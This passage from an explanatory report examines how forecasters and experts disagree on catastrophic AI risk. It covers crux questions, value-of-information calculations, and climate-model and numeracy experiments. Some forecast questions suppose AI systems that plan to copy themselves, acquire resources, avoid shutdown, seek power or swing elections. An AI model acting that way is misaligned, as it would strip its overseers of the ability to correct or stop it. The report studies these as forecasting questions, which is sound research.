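To measure the size of each change, the institute used logarithms, since it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The change from u to a new forecast v is:

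D(v, u) = v × log₁₀(v/u) + (1 − v) × log₁₀((1 − v)/(1 − u))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the forecast stays the same. The value of information is the average change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = p × D(y, u) + (1 − p) × D(n, u)

In the example, the change is about 0.054 after a yes and 0.0025 after a no, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, which is worth 0.244 to someone who gives it a 25% chance. The question in the example is worth about 5% of that.

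The project found roughly that. The most informative question scored 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic, though the maximum is far smaller for someone who is already nearly certain.

The law of total probability also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their forecast. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will take them above 1%, because the average of their future forecasts would then be higher than today's. So a low expected change follows from a confident forecast and doesn't show that the person is closed-minded.

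### When two people can expect to agree more

A question might change both people's forecasts without bringing them closer. The institute therefore also calculated the *value of discrimination*, which is how much a pair's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. It measures the disagreement between forecasts a and b as:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

The value of discrimination is today's G minus the average G after the answer arrives. To calculate that average, the institute combines the two people's probabilities of a yes into one by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means that the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

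It is easier to see when a gap can shrink by working in percentage points. Let p, y and n be the concerned person's numbers, q, y′ and n′ the sceptic's, and w the compromise probability. As long as the concerned person stays above the sceptic after either answer:

expected gap = today's gap − (p − w) × (y − n) − (w − q) × (y′ − n′)

If the two people agree on how likely a yes is, p, w and q are all equal, both corrections are zero, and the expected gap equals today's gap. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement would stay the same or grow. So however important a question is, two people can expect it to narrow their disagreement only if they differ on how likely a yes is.

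Whether the gap shrinks should also depend on who thinks the alarming answer more likely. If the concerned person does, the gap should shrink, because either answer would surprise one of them and move that person towards the other. If the concerned person gives more probability to a reassuring answer than the sceptic does, the gap should grow.

### The best crux they found

The question that did most to bring the camps together was whether METR, or another group with similar aims, would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this was the best crux for 49, counting its quick and in-depth versions together. The next best question was the top crux for only seven.

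Two pairs show how it works. The names are aliases:

| Participant | Chance of a yes | Forecast today | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Flint (sceptic) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Riley (concerned) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 23.9% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes answer would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more, while a no answer would narrow it to 19.2. Using a compromise probability of 22% for a yes, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than at the start.

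Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 21.48 points, and call it a 5.35% reduction. That percentage is correct on their logarithmic scale, but they seem to have also applied it to the gap in points, which shrinks by about 4.6%. Either way, the best crux should close only about a twentieth of the gap for a typical pair.

Blake and Yael would not both expect even that. The expected gap barely changes under Yael's probability of a yes but falls by 1.8 points under Blake's, because Blake thinks Yael overestimates the chance of a yes and will probably have to move toward Blake's view.

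The question should close much more of the gap between Flint and Riley, about 23%. The main difference is that they disagree far more about the answer. Flint puts the chance of a yes at 1%, and Riley puts it at 55%.

The median sceptic also put the chance of a yes at 1%, and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned group becoming somewhat less worried if several more years of progress produce no AI with these abilities.

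People also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some concerned participants would find it reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might barely pass and never use the abilities. People answering the same conditional question may therefore picture quite different futures. Someone who already fears AI may imagine a system that resists governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine one that only technically passes.

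### Each camp had its own cruxes

These are some of the other questions about events before 2030, with each camp's median forecasts. Because each number is a separate median, the rows don't have to obey the law of total probability:

| Event | Concerned: chance of a yes | Catastrophe after yes / no | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Catastrophe after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
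| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
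| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. Participants probably thought that if people whose reasoning they trust became more or less worried, those people would have seen something important, rather than meaning that they would follow the crowd. They didn't trust the other side as much. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if alignment researchers changed theirs.

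That question should also increase disagreement more than any other, by about 10% for the median pair, because the concerned participants consider the reassuring answer much more likely than the sceptics do.

The camps' other cruxes also differed, so an answer that settled one camp's doubts would often matter little to the other. The concerned group wanted to know about war and progress in alignment. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would be able to build a technology that could kill everyone, and whether AI would visibly seek power, for instance by swinging an election on its own.

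Six questions would not have changed either camp's median forecast. They included whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI and whether AI would write successful apps. One reason was poor wording. For example, both camps cared about *instrumental convergence*, Carlsmith's starting idea that power is useful for almost any goal, but one of these questions asked only for four peer-reviewed examples. Some participants thought researchers could easily produce those whether or not AI was dangerous.

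The two groups' widest disagreement about the economy was over whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%, and no sceptic gave a higher probability than any concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI capable of producing such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it. Agreeing on the growth forecasts of a model like GATE would therefore not bring people much closer to agreeing on the danger.

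### Closer forecasts for the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The list included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average wellbeing below 4 on a 10-point scale, if AI was responsible. The medians were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
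| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both camps also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

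The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. The last few percent of tasks might include some of the most important, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and training data might run out. People might also decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive to run.

The camps agreed less than their similar totals of 40% and 30% suggest, because they had different outcomes in mind. Their median probabilities were 12% and 0.02% for AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, and 2% and 4% for a large drop in wellbeing caused by people misusing AI. Similarly, two of Carlsmith's reviewers reached equal totals for opposite reasons.

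Still, these answers suggest that much of the dispute is about the interval between AI that can do most mental work and AI that dominates the world. Takeoff models such as Davidson's are meant to estimate part of that interval. One of the better shared cruxes, also relevant to it, was whether the computing power needed for the best result on a leading benchmark would fall by a factor of 100 within a single month. The median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2030 was 15% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and nearly everyone agreed that it would be a bad sign.

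### What each camp counts as evidence

Some of the disagreement was about how to predict unusual events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world tends to change slowly and that theories about the future often fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would carry on safely beside something much cleverer.

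Each camp also argued that the other's view depended on a long chain of conditions, much as Carlsmith and Soares had. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where these habits of mind come from. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in a forum post announcing the report that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part. The way participants were selected makes this hard to judge. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group came from that pool, so differences between the camps could reflect training or profession as much as beliefs about AI.

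### How solid are the conditional forecasts?

No one has shown that people can forecast technology over 80 years, and there is little evidence on whether they can say how a future event would change their minds. Answers to one question in the project suggest that people find the second task difficult. The question was whether, by 2030, there would be two separate disasters in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In quick forecasts, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than their forecast without any such disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

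People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI.

The sample was so small that most of the rankings could be due to chance, although those of the top few questions were fairly robust. The institute also asked about each event separately. If evaluators find AI that can copy itself, AI is probably also writing and releasing other AI, and a participant might react much more strongly to both together than to either alone.

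Some readers of the announcement objected to the questions. One mostly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind, and found the focus on extinction potentially misleading. The same reader couldn't tell whether AI would count as having "displaced" humans if people took the advice of trustworthy AI systems or gradually merged with them. If participants interpreted that question differently, this may explain part of the 405-year gap between the camps' answers. Another reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong copy of the post, complained that one of the detailed criteria for a yes was much harder to meet than the others, because it would take a human team of engineers.

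### Asking experts to build the questions

In a second project, the institute tested whether a different method could find better cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one-hour interviews with 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, and would noticeably raise their estimate. Assuming it had happened, they named another for a later date, and so on. These events formed a *conditional tree*, a diagram with a new estimate of the risk at the end of each branch.

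The institute's staff turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration gave each question about a minute's thought, and staff used their answers and other criteria to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, while 11 concerned experts each answered a random selection.

For the superforecasters, the most informative question was whether by 2050 AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. This question had 6.3% of the maximum value of information. The most informative question for 2030, with 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet.

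That second average depends heavily on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person, while the average for the other seven was about 0.5% of the maximum.

For the experts, the most informative question was whether there would still be no AI by 2070 that was both generally capable and demonstrably aligned. It scored nearly 15% of the maximum. Questions about 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9%, compared with only 0.6% for questions about 2030. The concerned side expects the most telling evidence to arrive after 2030, which may help explain why the search for cruxes before then had disappointing results.

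Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Part of this advantage may be an artefact of selection, because the same superforecasters' quick ratings had helped decide which interview questions stayed on the list. The website questions also weren't written to find cruxes.

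One mistake in the project is relevant to how well the camps understand each other. To shorten the list of questions, the institute had five colleagues who had spent a lot of time with concerned experts rate them on the experts' behalf. Among questions about 2030, those the stand-ins rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the experts. One question, about AI buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year by itself, ranked second with the experts, though staff had picked it at random from the half the stand-ins rated lower. Only four or five experts rated each question, so this could be chance, but it suggests that predicting what would change another person's mind is harder than summarising their arguments.

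The institute also asked seven of the superforecasters about four of the top questions in combination, which the adversarial collaboration hadn't done. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four bad events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The sceptics' 10% is about half the 20% that the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration gave without assuming any of these events, although the two projects defined the disaster differently.

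Anyone can try this in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting website, by forecasting the main question, four of the most informative indicators, and how each indicator would change the risk.

### What has happened since

It's too soon to say which camp predicted this decade better, because most of the questions from 2023 stay open until the end of 2030 unless they resolve yes earlier. The 2022 tournament offers some early evidence: the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

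Such surprises wouldn't necessarily change the sceptics' minds. In 2023 the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.1% whether or not AI learned to solve new mathematical problems, and progress in coding made no difference either. Many sceptics already expected AI to become very capable, and they wanted evidence of it doing harm or seeking power.

Two sceptics have still raised their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed the superforecasters in July 2023 and questioned seven of them again in early 2024. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. Recent events may have persuaded the two, or they may have reconsidered while working through the combinations of events. No comparable later forecasts from the concerned group seem to be public.

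### Looking for agreement without a model

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried a different approach with two of their best-known critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) had argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did. In November 2025 the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They listed statements both sides already accepted rather than asking what would change anyone's probability of catastrophe. Both accepted, for example, that alignment is unsolved and that AI companies should be more transparent.

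Some of the statements were conditional. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree about whether and when it will arrive. The institute's participants had also ended up closer on what powerful AI might eventually do than on how soon it might do it. The two sides found their common ground without probabilities, but their joint statement contains no number that either could revise when new evidence comes in.

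## What do experiments and climate models show about letting people change the assumptions?

No published study seems to have measured how using an AI risk model with adjustable assumptions changes people's beliefs. The forecasters who spent eight weeks looking for cruxes barely changed their views, but they were arguing with each other, not adjusting a model. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mostly from climate change, where people have used adjustable models for longer, and from experiments on how people read data.

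The closest studies on AI tested other ways of changing minds, with weak results. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with several statements before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their answers significantly. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey in which researchers told some Americans that human-level AI could arrive within a few years and gave others a later date. People given the earlier date weren't significantly more alarmed, and hardly anyone's policy preferences changed. Many playgrounds produce a date, so this result is mildly discouraging, although people may take a date more seriously if they calculated it from their own assumptions.

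More active methods can at least change how people feel. In the two experiments behind *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI to write a personal scenario about a long-term risk. The risk then felt closer to them than it did to people who had read an expert's scenario, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.3 small and 0.8 large. The scenarios changed attitudes less reliably.

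### Nordhaus tries Stern's numbers

The dispute between William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern over the discount rate is the clearest case of someone using a model to find the crux of a disagreement. In 2006 Stern's review for the British government called for large, immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus, using his model DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), favoured modest cuts that would grow over time. In 2007 Nordhaus published a test of whether discounting explained the difference. He put Stern's discounting assumptions into DICE and left its climate science and damage estimates unchanged.

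*Debating Climate Economics*, a guide to the dispute, gives the example of a 3% discount rate, at which £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. Economists often calculate the rate with the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is *pure time preference*, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. The parameter η is the same quantity as γ in Jones's model of growth and extinction. A dollar does twice as much good for someone half as rich if η is 1, four times as much if η is 2, and eight times as much if η is 3. Future people will probably be richer than people today, so a higher η makes their losses count for less.

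Nordhaus ran DICE three times. The rates below all use growth of 1.3% a year, which was Stern's assumption, so that only ρ and η differ:

| Run | ρ | η | Discount rate | Best carbon price for 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's usual values | 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $35 |
| Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $360 |
| Stern's ρ, with η raised to match market interest rates | 0.1% | about 3 | 4.0% | $36 |

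(A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so $35 is a little under $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, and $360 is about $98.)

With Stern's values, the carbon price rose tenfold, and the best policy was to cut emissions by more than half almost at once instead of by about a seventh. Nordhaus had largely reproduced Stern's conclusion using his own climate equations. The effect is large because discounting compounds. A loss of $1 million a hundred years from now is worth about $249,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $18,000 at 4.1%.

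The third run is the most useful for finding the crux. The public argument was largely about ρ, since it seems unfair to count people for less only because they are born later. But Nordhaus kept Stern's ρ, raised η, and got his original carbon price again. Someone can therefore agree with Stern that all generations count equally and still favour a low carbon price, on the grounds that people today are poorer than their descendants will be. A visitor who moved only the ρ slider would probably have attributed the disagreement to the wrong parameter.

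### What the discount rate left open

After the test, Nordhaus and Stern still disagreed about which rate to use. Nordhaus thought it should be consistent with the returns economists observe on investments. Stern thought markets were a poor guide to what one generation owes another. Stern's 0.1% also combines a value judgment with a forecast. He gave no weight to a person's date of birth, and included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. By that reasoning, someone who thinks humanity has a 25% chance of dying out by 2100 should use about 0.4%.

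Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but argued that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they had assumed. On this view, using either 1.4% or 4.1% as the only setting implies too much confidence in that figure.

Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, ran a version of DICE in which goods that nature provides become scarcer as the rest of the economy grows, so people value them more and more. They found that this could justify about as much extra action as a low discount rate does. Nobody could have made this change by adjusting ρ and η, because it altered the model's structure. Although the discount rate was enough to explain the gap between Nordhaus and Stern, a person could therefore accept Nordhaus's rate and still agree with Stern about policy.

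The discount rate's importance also depended on the model. *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (Nordhaus, 2011) still listed it among the field's major open questions. Reviewing a later book by Nordhaus, The New York Review of Books reported that his models now suggested, to his surprise, that the rate made little difference to the best policy and only slightly raised the amount of warming the world should accept. An input that strongly affects one output, such as today's carbon price, may have much less effect on another, such as the eventual amount of warming.

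Despite these limits, Nordhaus's test did more to explain a disagreement than most uses of AI playgrounds have. He entered Stern's assumptions in his own model, which he understood and trusted, and published the result even though it showed that those assumptions led to Stern's policy.

### Negotiating inside a climate model

Far more people have used C-ROADS, a simple climate model that runs in about a second on a laptop. Most encounter it through World Climate, a role-playing exercise that lasts 90 minutes to three hours. Participants split into six delegations, such as China and the European Union, and negotiate emissions cuts. A facilitator enters their pledges into C-ROADS, which projects how much the planet would warm by 2100. The delegations then negotiate again.

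*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) describes a role-play in which the first round of pledges always falls short of the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The pledges often lead to about 3.3°C. Many participants are surprised that carbon dioxide keeps building up in the atmosphere even though their pledges make emissions fall slightly. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, in which the water keeps rising as long as more flows in than drains out.

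Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed people before and after 39 sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants in total. They could use the answers of 42%:

| Measure | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know that people are the main cause of climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understand how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of the effects of climate change (out of 100) | 89 | 92 | 0.35 |
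| Sense of urgency (out of 100) | 74 | 79 | 0.38 |
| Hope (out of 100) | 61 | 65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act (out of 100) | 81 | 85 | 0.28 |

The accumulation result is probably the most impressive, because highly educated adults often get such questions wrong, and lectures on the facts of climate change don't necessarily correct the mistake. But half the participants still got the question wrong after the exercise.

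The study also offers some evidence that an adjustable model can reach people whose politics incline them to doubt its message. About 40% of the American participants opposed government regulation of markets. The share of these opponents who knew that people cause climate change rose from 65% to 82%, while the share among supporters of regulation rose from 86% to 91%. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 9. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups afterwards, but they used a very strict threshold because they ran 104 tests. The remaining difference would be significant by the usual threshold.

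*Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation*, a follow-up by Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, grouped 2,080 Americans by their values instead. Those who favoured individual freedom and clear social hierarchies started out less concerned about the climate than those who favoured equality and community, and changed their answers more.

Neither study had a comparison group, which makes it hard to tell what caused the changes. People may have learned from the slides, from each other or from the first survey, which revealed what the researchers were interested in. They may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. In the 2018 study, the researchers ran many of the sessions, and some of them worked for Climate Interactive, which develops C-ROADS. The second survey came at most a few days after the exercise, so it can't show whether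 the effects lasted or whether anyone acted on their intentions.

The missing comparison group matters most for the finding that people who began with the least concern changed the most. The urgency score rose from 59 to 69 in the bottom third and fell from 88 to 87 in the top third. Rooney-Varga and colleagues point out that high scorers had little room to rise. But people who score unusually low or high on one survey tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing happens in between. This can't explain why the average score rose, but it may explain part of the difference between the groups.

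Self-selection and low survey response turned out to be less serious worries. About 44% of participants had to take part for a course or programme unrelated to climate change, and they gained about as much as the volunteers. Sessions in which few people completed the surveys gave similar results to the rest.

People who came to feel more urgency or hope were more likely to say they would act, but people who gained more knowledge were not. A rise in concern after using a model therefore doesn't show that a person understood it.

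World Climate also differs from an AI playground in that participants choose policies, while the assumptions about how the climate works normally stay fixed. C-ROADS does let users change some of those assumptions, including how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases, but Rooney-Varga and colleagues did not report whether doing so affected anyone's beliefs. The evidence for En-ROADS, a related model that covers energy as well as climate, has the same gap. An early evaluation of a role-playing exercise built on En-ROADS found gains in knowledge and emotional engagement, and focus groups liked the exercise, but participants were again testing policies.

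### Guessing before seeing the data

In 2015 The New York Times asked readers to draw a line showing how children's chances of going to college depend on their parents' income. It then drew the real line over theirs. Adjustable models could similarly ask visitors what result they expect before showing it.

Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, tested whether guessing first helps people remember data. They showed 378 people recruited online how Americans of different ethnic groups and incomes had voted in two states in 2008. Some saw the figures as charts and others as text. Before seeing the data, some had to predict part of it. Some also had to write an explanation, either of the data or of the gap between the data and their prediction. After a few minutes on an unrelated puzzle, everyone tried to recall the figures.

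Compared with people who had only looked at the charts, these groups were closer to the true percentages:

| What people did with the charts | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Predicted, then explained the gap | 4.1 percentage points |
| Predicted, then got feedback on the gap | 3.5 points |
| Explained the data without predicting | 3.5 points |
| Predicted only | 2.3 points |

The differences among these four groups could be due to chance, so prediction may be no better than other tasks that make people think about a chart. Prediction didn't help people who read the figures as text. With unfamiliar data on blood sugar in mice, it helped only when people also explained the gap or got feedback. With data on the calories in fast food, which people could already guess fairly well, none of the tasks helped.

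Predicting also had a drawback. In 76% of cases, people later misremembered the figure in the same direction as their wrong guess, either too high or too low. The Uncertain Future's developers worried that visitors would stay too close to the defaults. Asking visitors to guess first may reduce that problem, but they may then stay too close to their own guesses.

*Imagining Replications* (Hullman, Kay and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to uncertainty. Participants predicted graphically how an experiment's results would vary if scientists repeated it, which improved both their recall and their estimates of how uncertain the original result was. This is closer to what users of an adjustable model need, because they have to judge a range of possible results, not just one number.

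None of this shows that people changed their opinions, since a person can remember exactly how a group voted and still draw the same political conclusion. Later researchers tested opinions directly with a news article about drug overdoses, a more politically charged topic. Some readers drew their guess at the trend in deaths before seeing it, some picked a description of it from a menu, and others just read the article. Attitudes shifted somewhat in every group, but making a prediction did not significantly increase the shift. Readers who drew the trend were more surprised by the real one, but their surprise didn't lead to a larger shift. When the researchers added charts of very different trends for contrast, readers became more interested but remembered the main data less accurately.

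### Does skill with numbers make people fairer?

People who use AI playgrounds are probably better with numbers than most. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known experiment on whether being good with numbers makes people more open to unwelcome results.

They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then an invented study to interpret. In one version, the study was about a skin cream:

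| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is much bigger than the other numbers. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, which reversed the right answer.

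Most participants (59%) gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream question, numerate people did much better than others, whatever their politics. On the gun ban question, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. People whose politics matched the right answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics matched the wrong one, by 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and 25 points among the less numerate.

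Kahan and colleagues' explanation, which they called *motivated numeracy*, is that people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious answer. A conservative has a reason to check the table if it seems at first glance to show that a gun ban reduces crime, but stops there if the ban seems to increase crime. Numerate people benefit more from checking, so their selective effort pushes the two sides further apart.

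The same habit could easily affect someone using an AI risk calculator. A sceptic who gets 30% would assume an input is wrong and look for it, yet accept 0.5% without checking. Each step looks reasonable, but the sceptic has examined only the results that seemed too high.

### The replications

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the numeracy result. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that politics affected people's answers, but did not find a larger effect among more numerate people. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 western Europeans similar problems about immigration. They reported reproducing motivated numeracy, but found no sign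 that highly numerate people were more polarised, which was the most striking part of the original finding.

Kahan and a co-author argued that failed replications had used small samples of people who were easy to recruit and did not represent the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* with a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as large as the original study's. They first confirmed with one of the original researchers that the sample was representative enough. They kept the numbers in the table but used five topics, including gun control, health care and taxes.

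People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped them about equally whether it did or not. On gun control, the gap was larger among less numerate people, who did 19 points better when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for more numerate people. This difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues list earlier independent attempts to show that skill with numbers increases partisan reading of data. One in Australia succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. Together with their own large study, these results make it unlikely that the effect is general. The evidence that people read data in their own side's favour is much stronger.

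It's less clear whether the cause is loyalty to a group or what people already believe about the topic. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 Americans recruited online. They found no motivated numeracy when they grouped people by political identity, but did when they grouped them by existing opinion about gun control. Stagnaro and colleagues had also checked for an effect of existing opinions on numerate people and found none. The Stagnaro result probably deserves more weight because its sample was larger and more representative. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan only after collecting 429 responses.

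*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, a study of climate opinions, had similarly mixed results. More numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy made people any less likely to favour their own side.

Yu and Opfer's most practical result is that people read the data more accurately when they can see the two proportions instead of calculating them. They drew each row of the table as a line of the same length and shaded part of it. Accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, and the lines helped whether or not the answer suited a person's politics. A clearer display can therefore correct much misreading without making anyone less partisan. An AI risk model might similarly show what share of a disagreement comes from each input, so that users don't have to calculate it from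 two columns of probabilities.

### Which findings apply to AI risk?

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Rooney-Varga and colleagues could count a change of mind about how carbon dioxide accumulates as learning, because scientists understand the process. But nobody can check an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI against a known answer. If visitors to an AI calculator become more worried, they may have understood something new, or the developer may have chosen alarming defaults.

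The bathtub lesson probably carries over best, because it concerns what follows from a set of assumptions. Users of AI models make comparable mistakes. In Davidson's takeoff model, for example, a smaller gap between partial and full automation delays full automation, which many people would not expect. Visitors to a playground could predict which way the date will move before they touch the slider, and then see the result. The model provides the right answer, so this would work even for events that may never happen. But it would teach visitors only how the model behaves, and the model could be wrong about AI.

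Asking visitors to predict data before they see it suits inputs that researchers measure often. Visitors could draw where they expect METR's time horizons or AI companies' revenue to be in six months, and the site could later show them how far off they were. The overdose experiments suggest that surprise alone wouldn't change many opinions. It might change more if visitors had also said in advance which setting they would change, and by how much, if their prediction turned out wrong.

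Partisanship could have a larger effect in an AI model than in Kahan's table. In the experiments, people favoured their own side even though the numbers they were given had only one correct reading. Users of a playground choose the numbers themselves, and no arithmetic can show that they chose badly. But Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become tied to group identity, and most people have thought less about AI risk than about guns. *The As-If Machine* suggests that making a risk feel close may change attitudes most when they are less established, so newcomers may be easier to influence than committed critics. That would make the defaults more important, especially since even newspapers have misread whose values they were.

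People who already have a detailed model will find Nordhaus's test the easiest to copy, but it works only if their opponent's assumptions fit into the same equations. Forecasts of AI timelines often meet that condition, and Kokotajlo did something similar when he tried an exponential trend in his own model. Disputes about catastrophe meet it less often because the two sides tend to disagree about which steps belong in the model.

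A direct experiment on AI playgrounds would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to a playground, a page with the same explanation and fixed results, or a playground where they had to enter an opponent's values before their own. Everyone would give their estimates before the session, right after it and a few months later. The site would record every setting people tried, so the researchers could see whether they stopped as soon as they got a result they liked. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the increase in hope after World Climate. At the $1.50 each that Kim and colleagues paid for a 19-minute session, 1,200 participants would cost $1,800.
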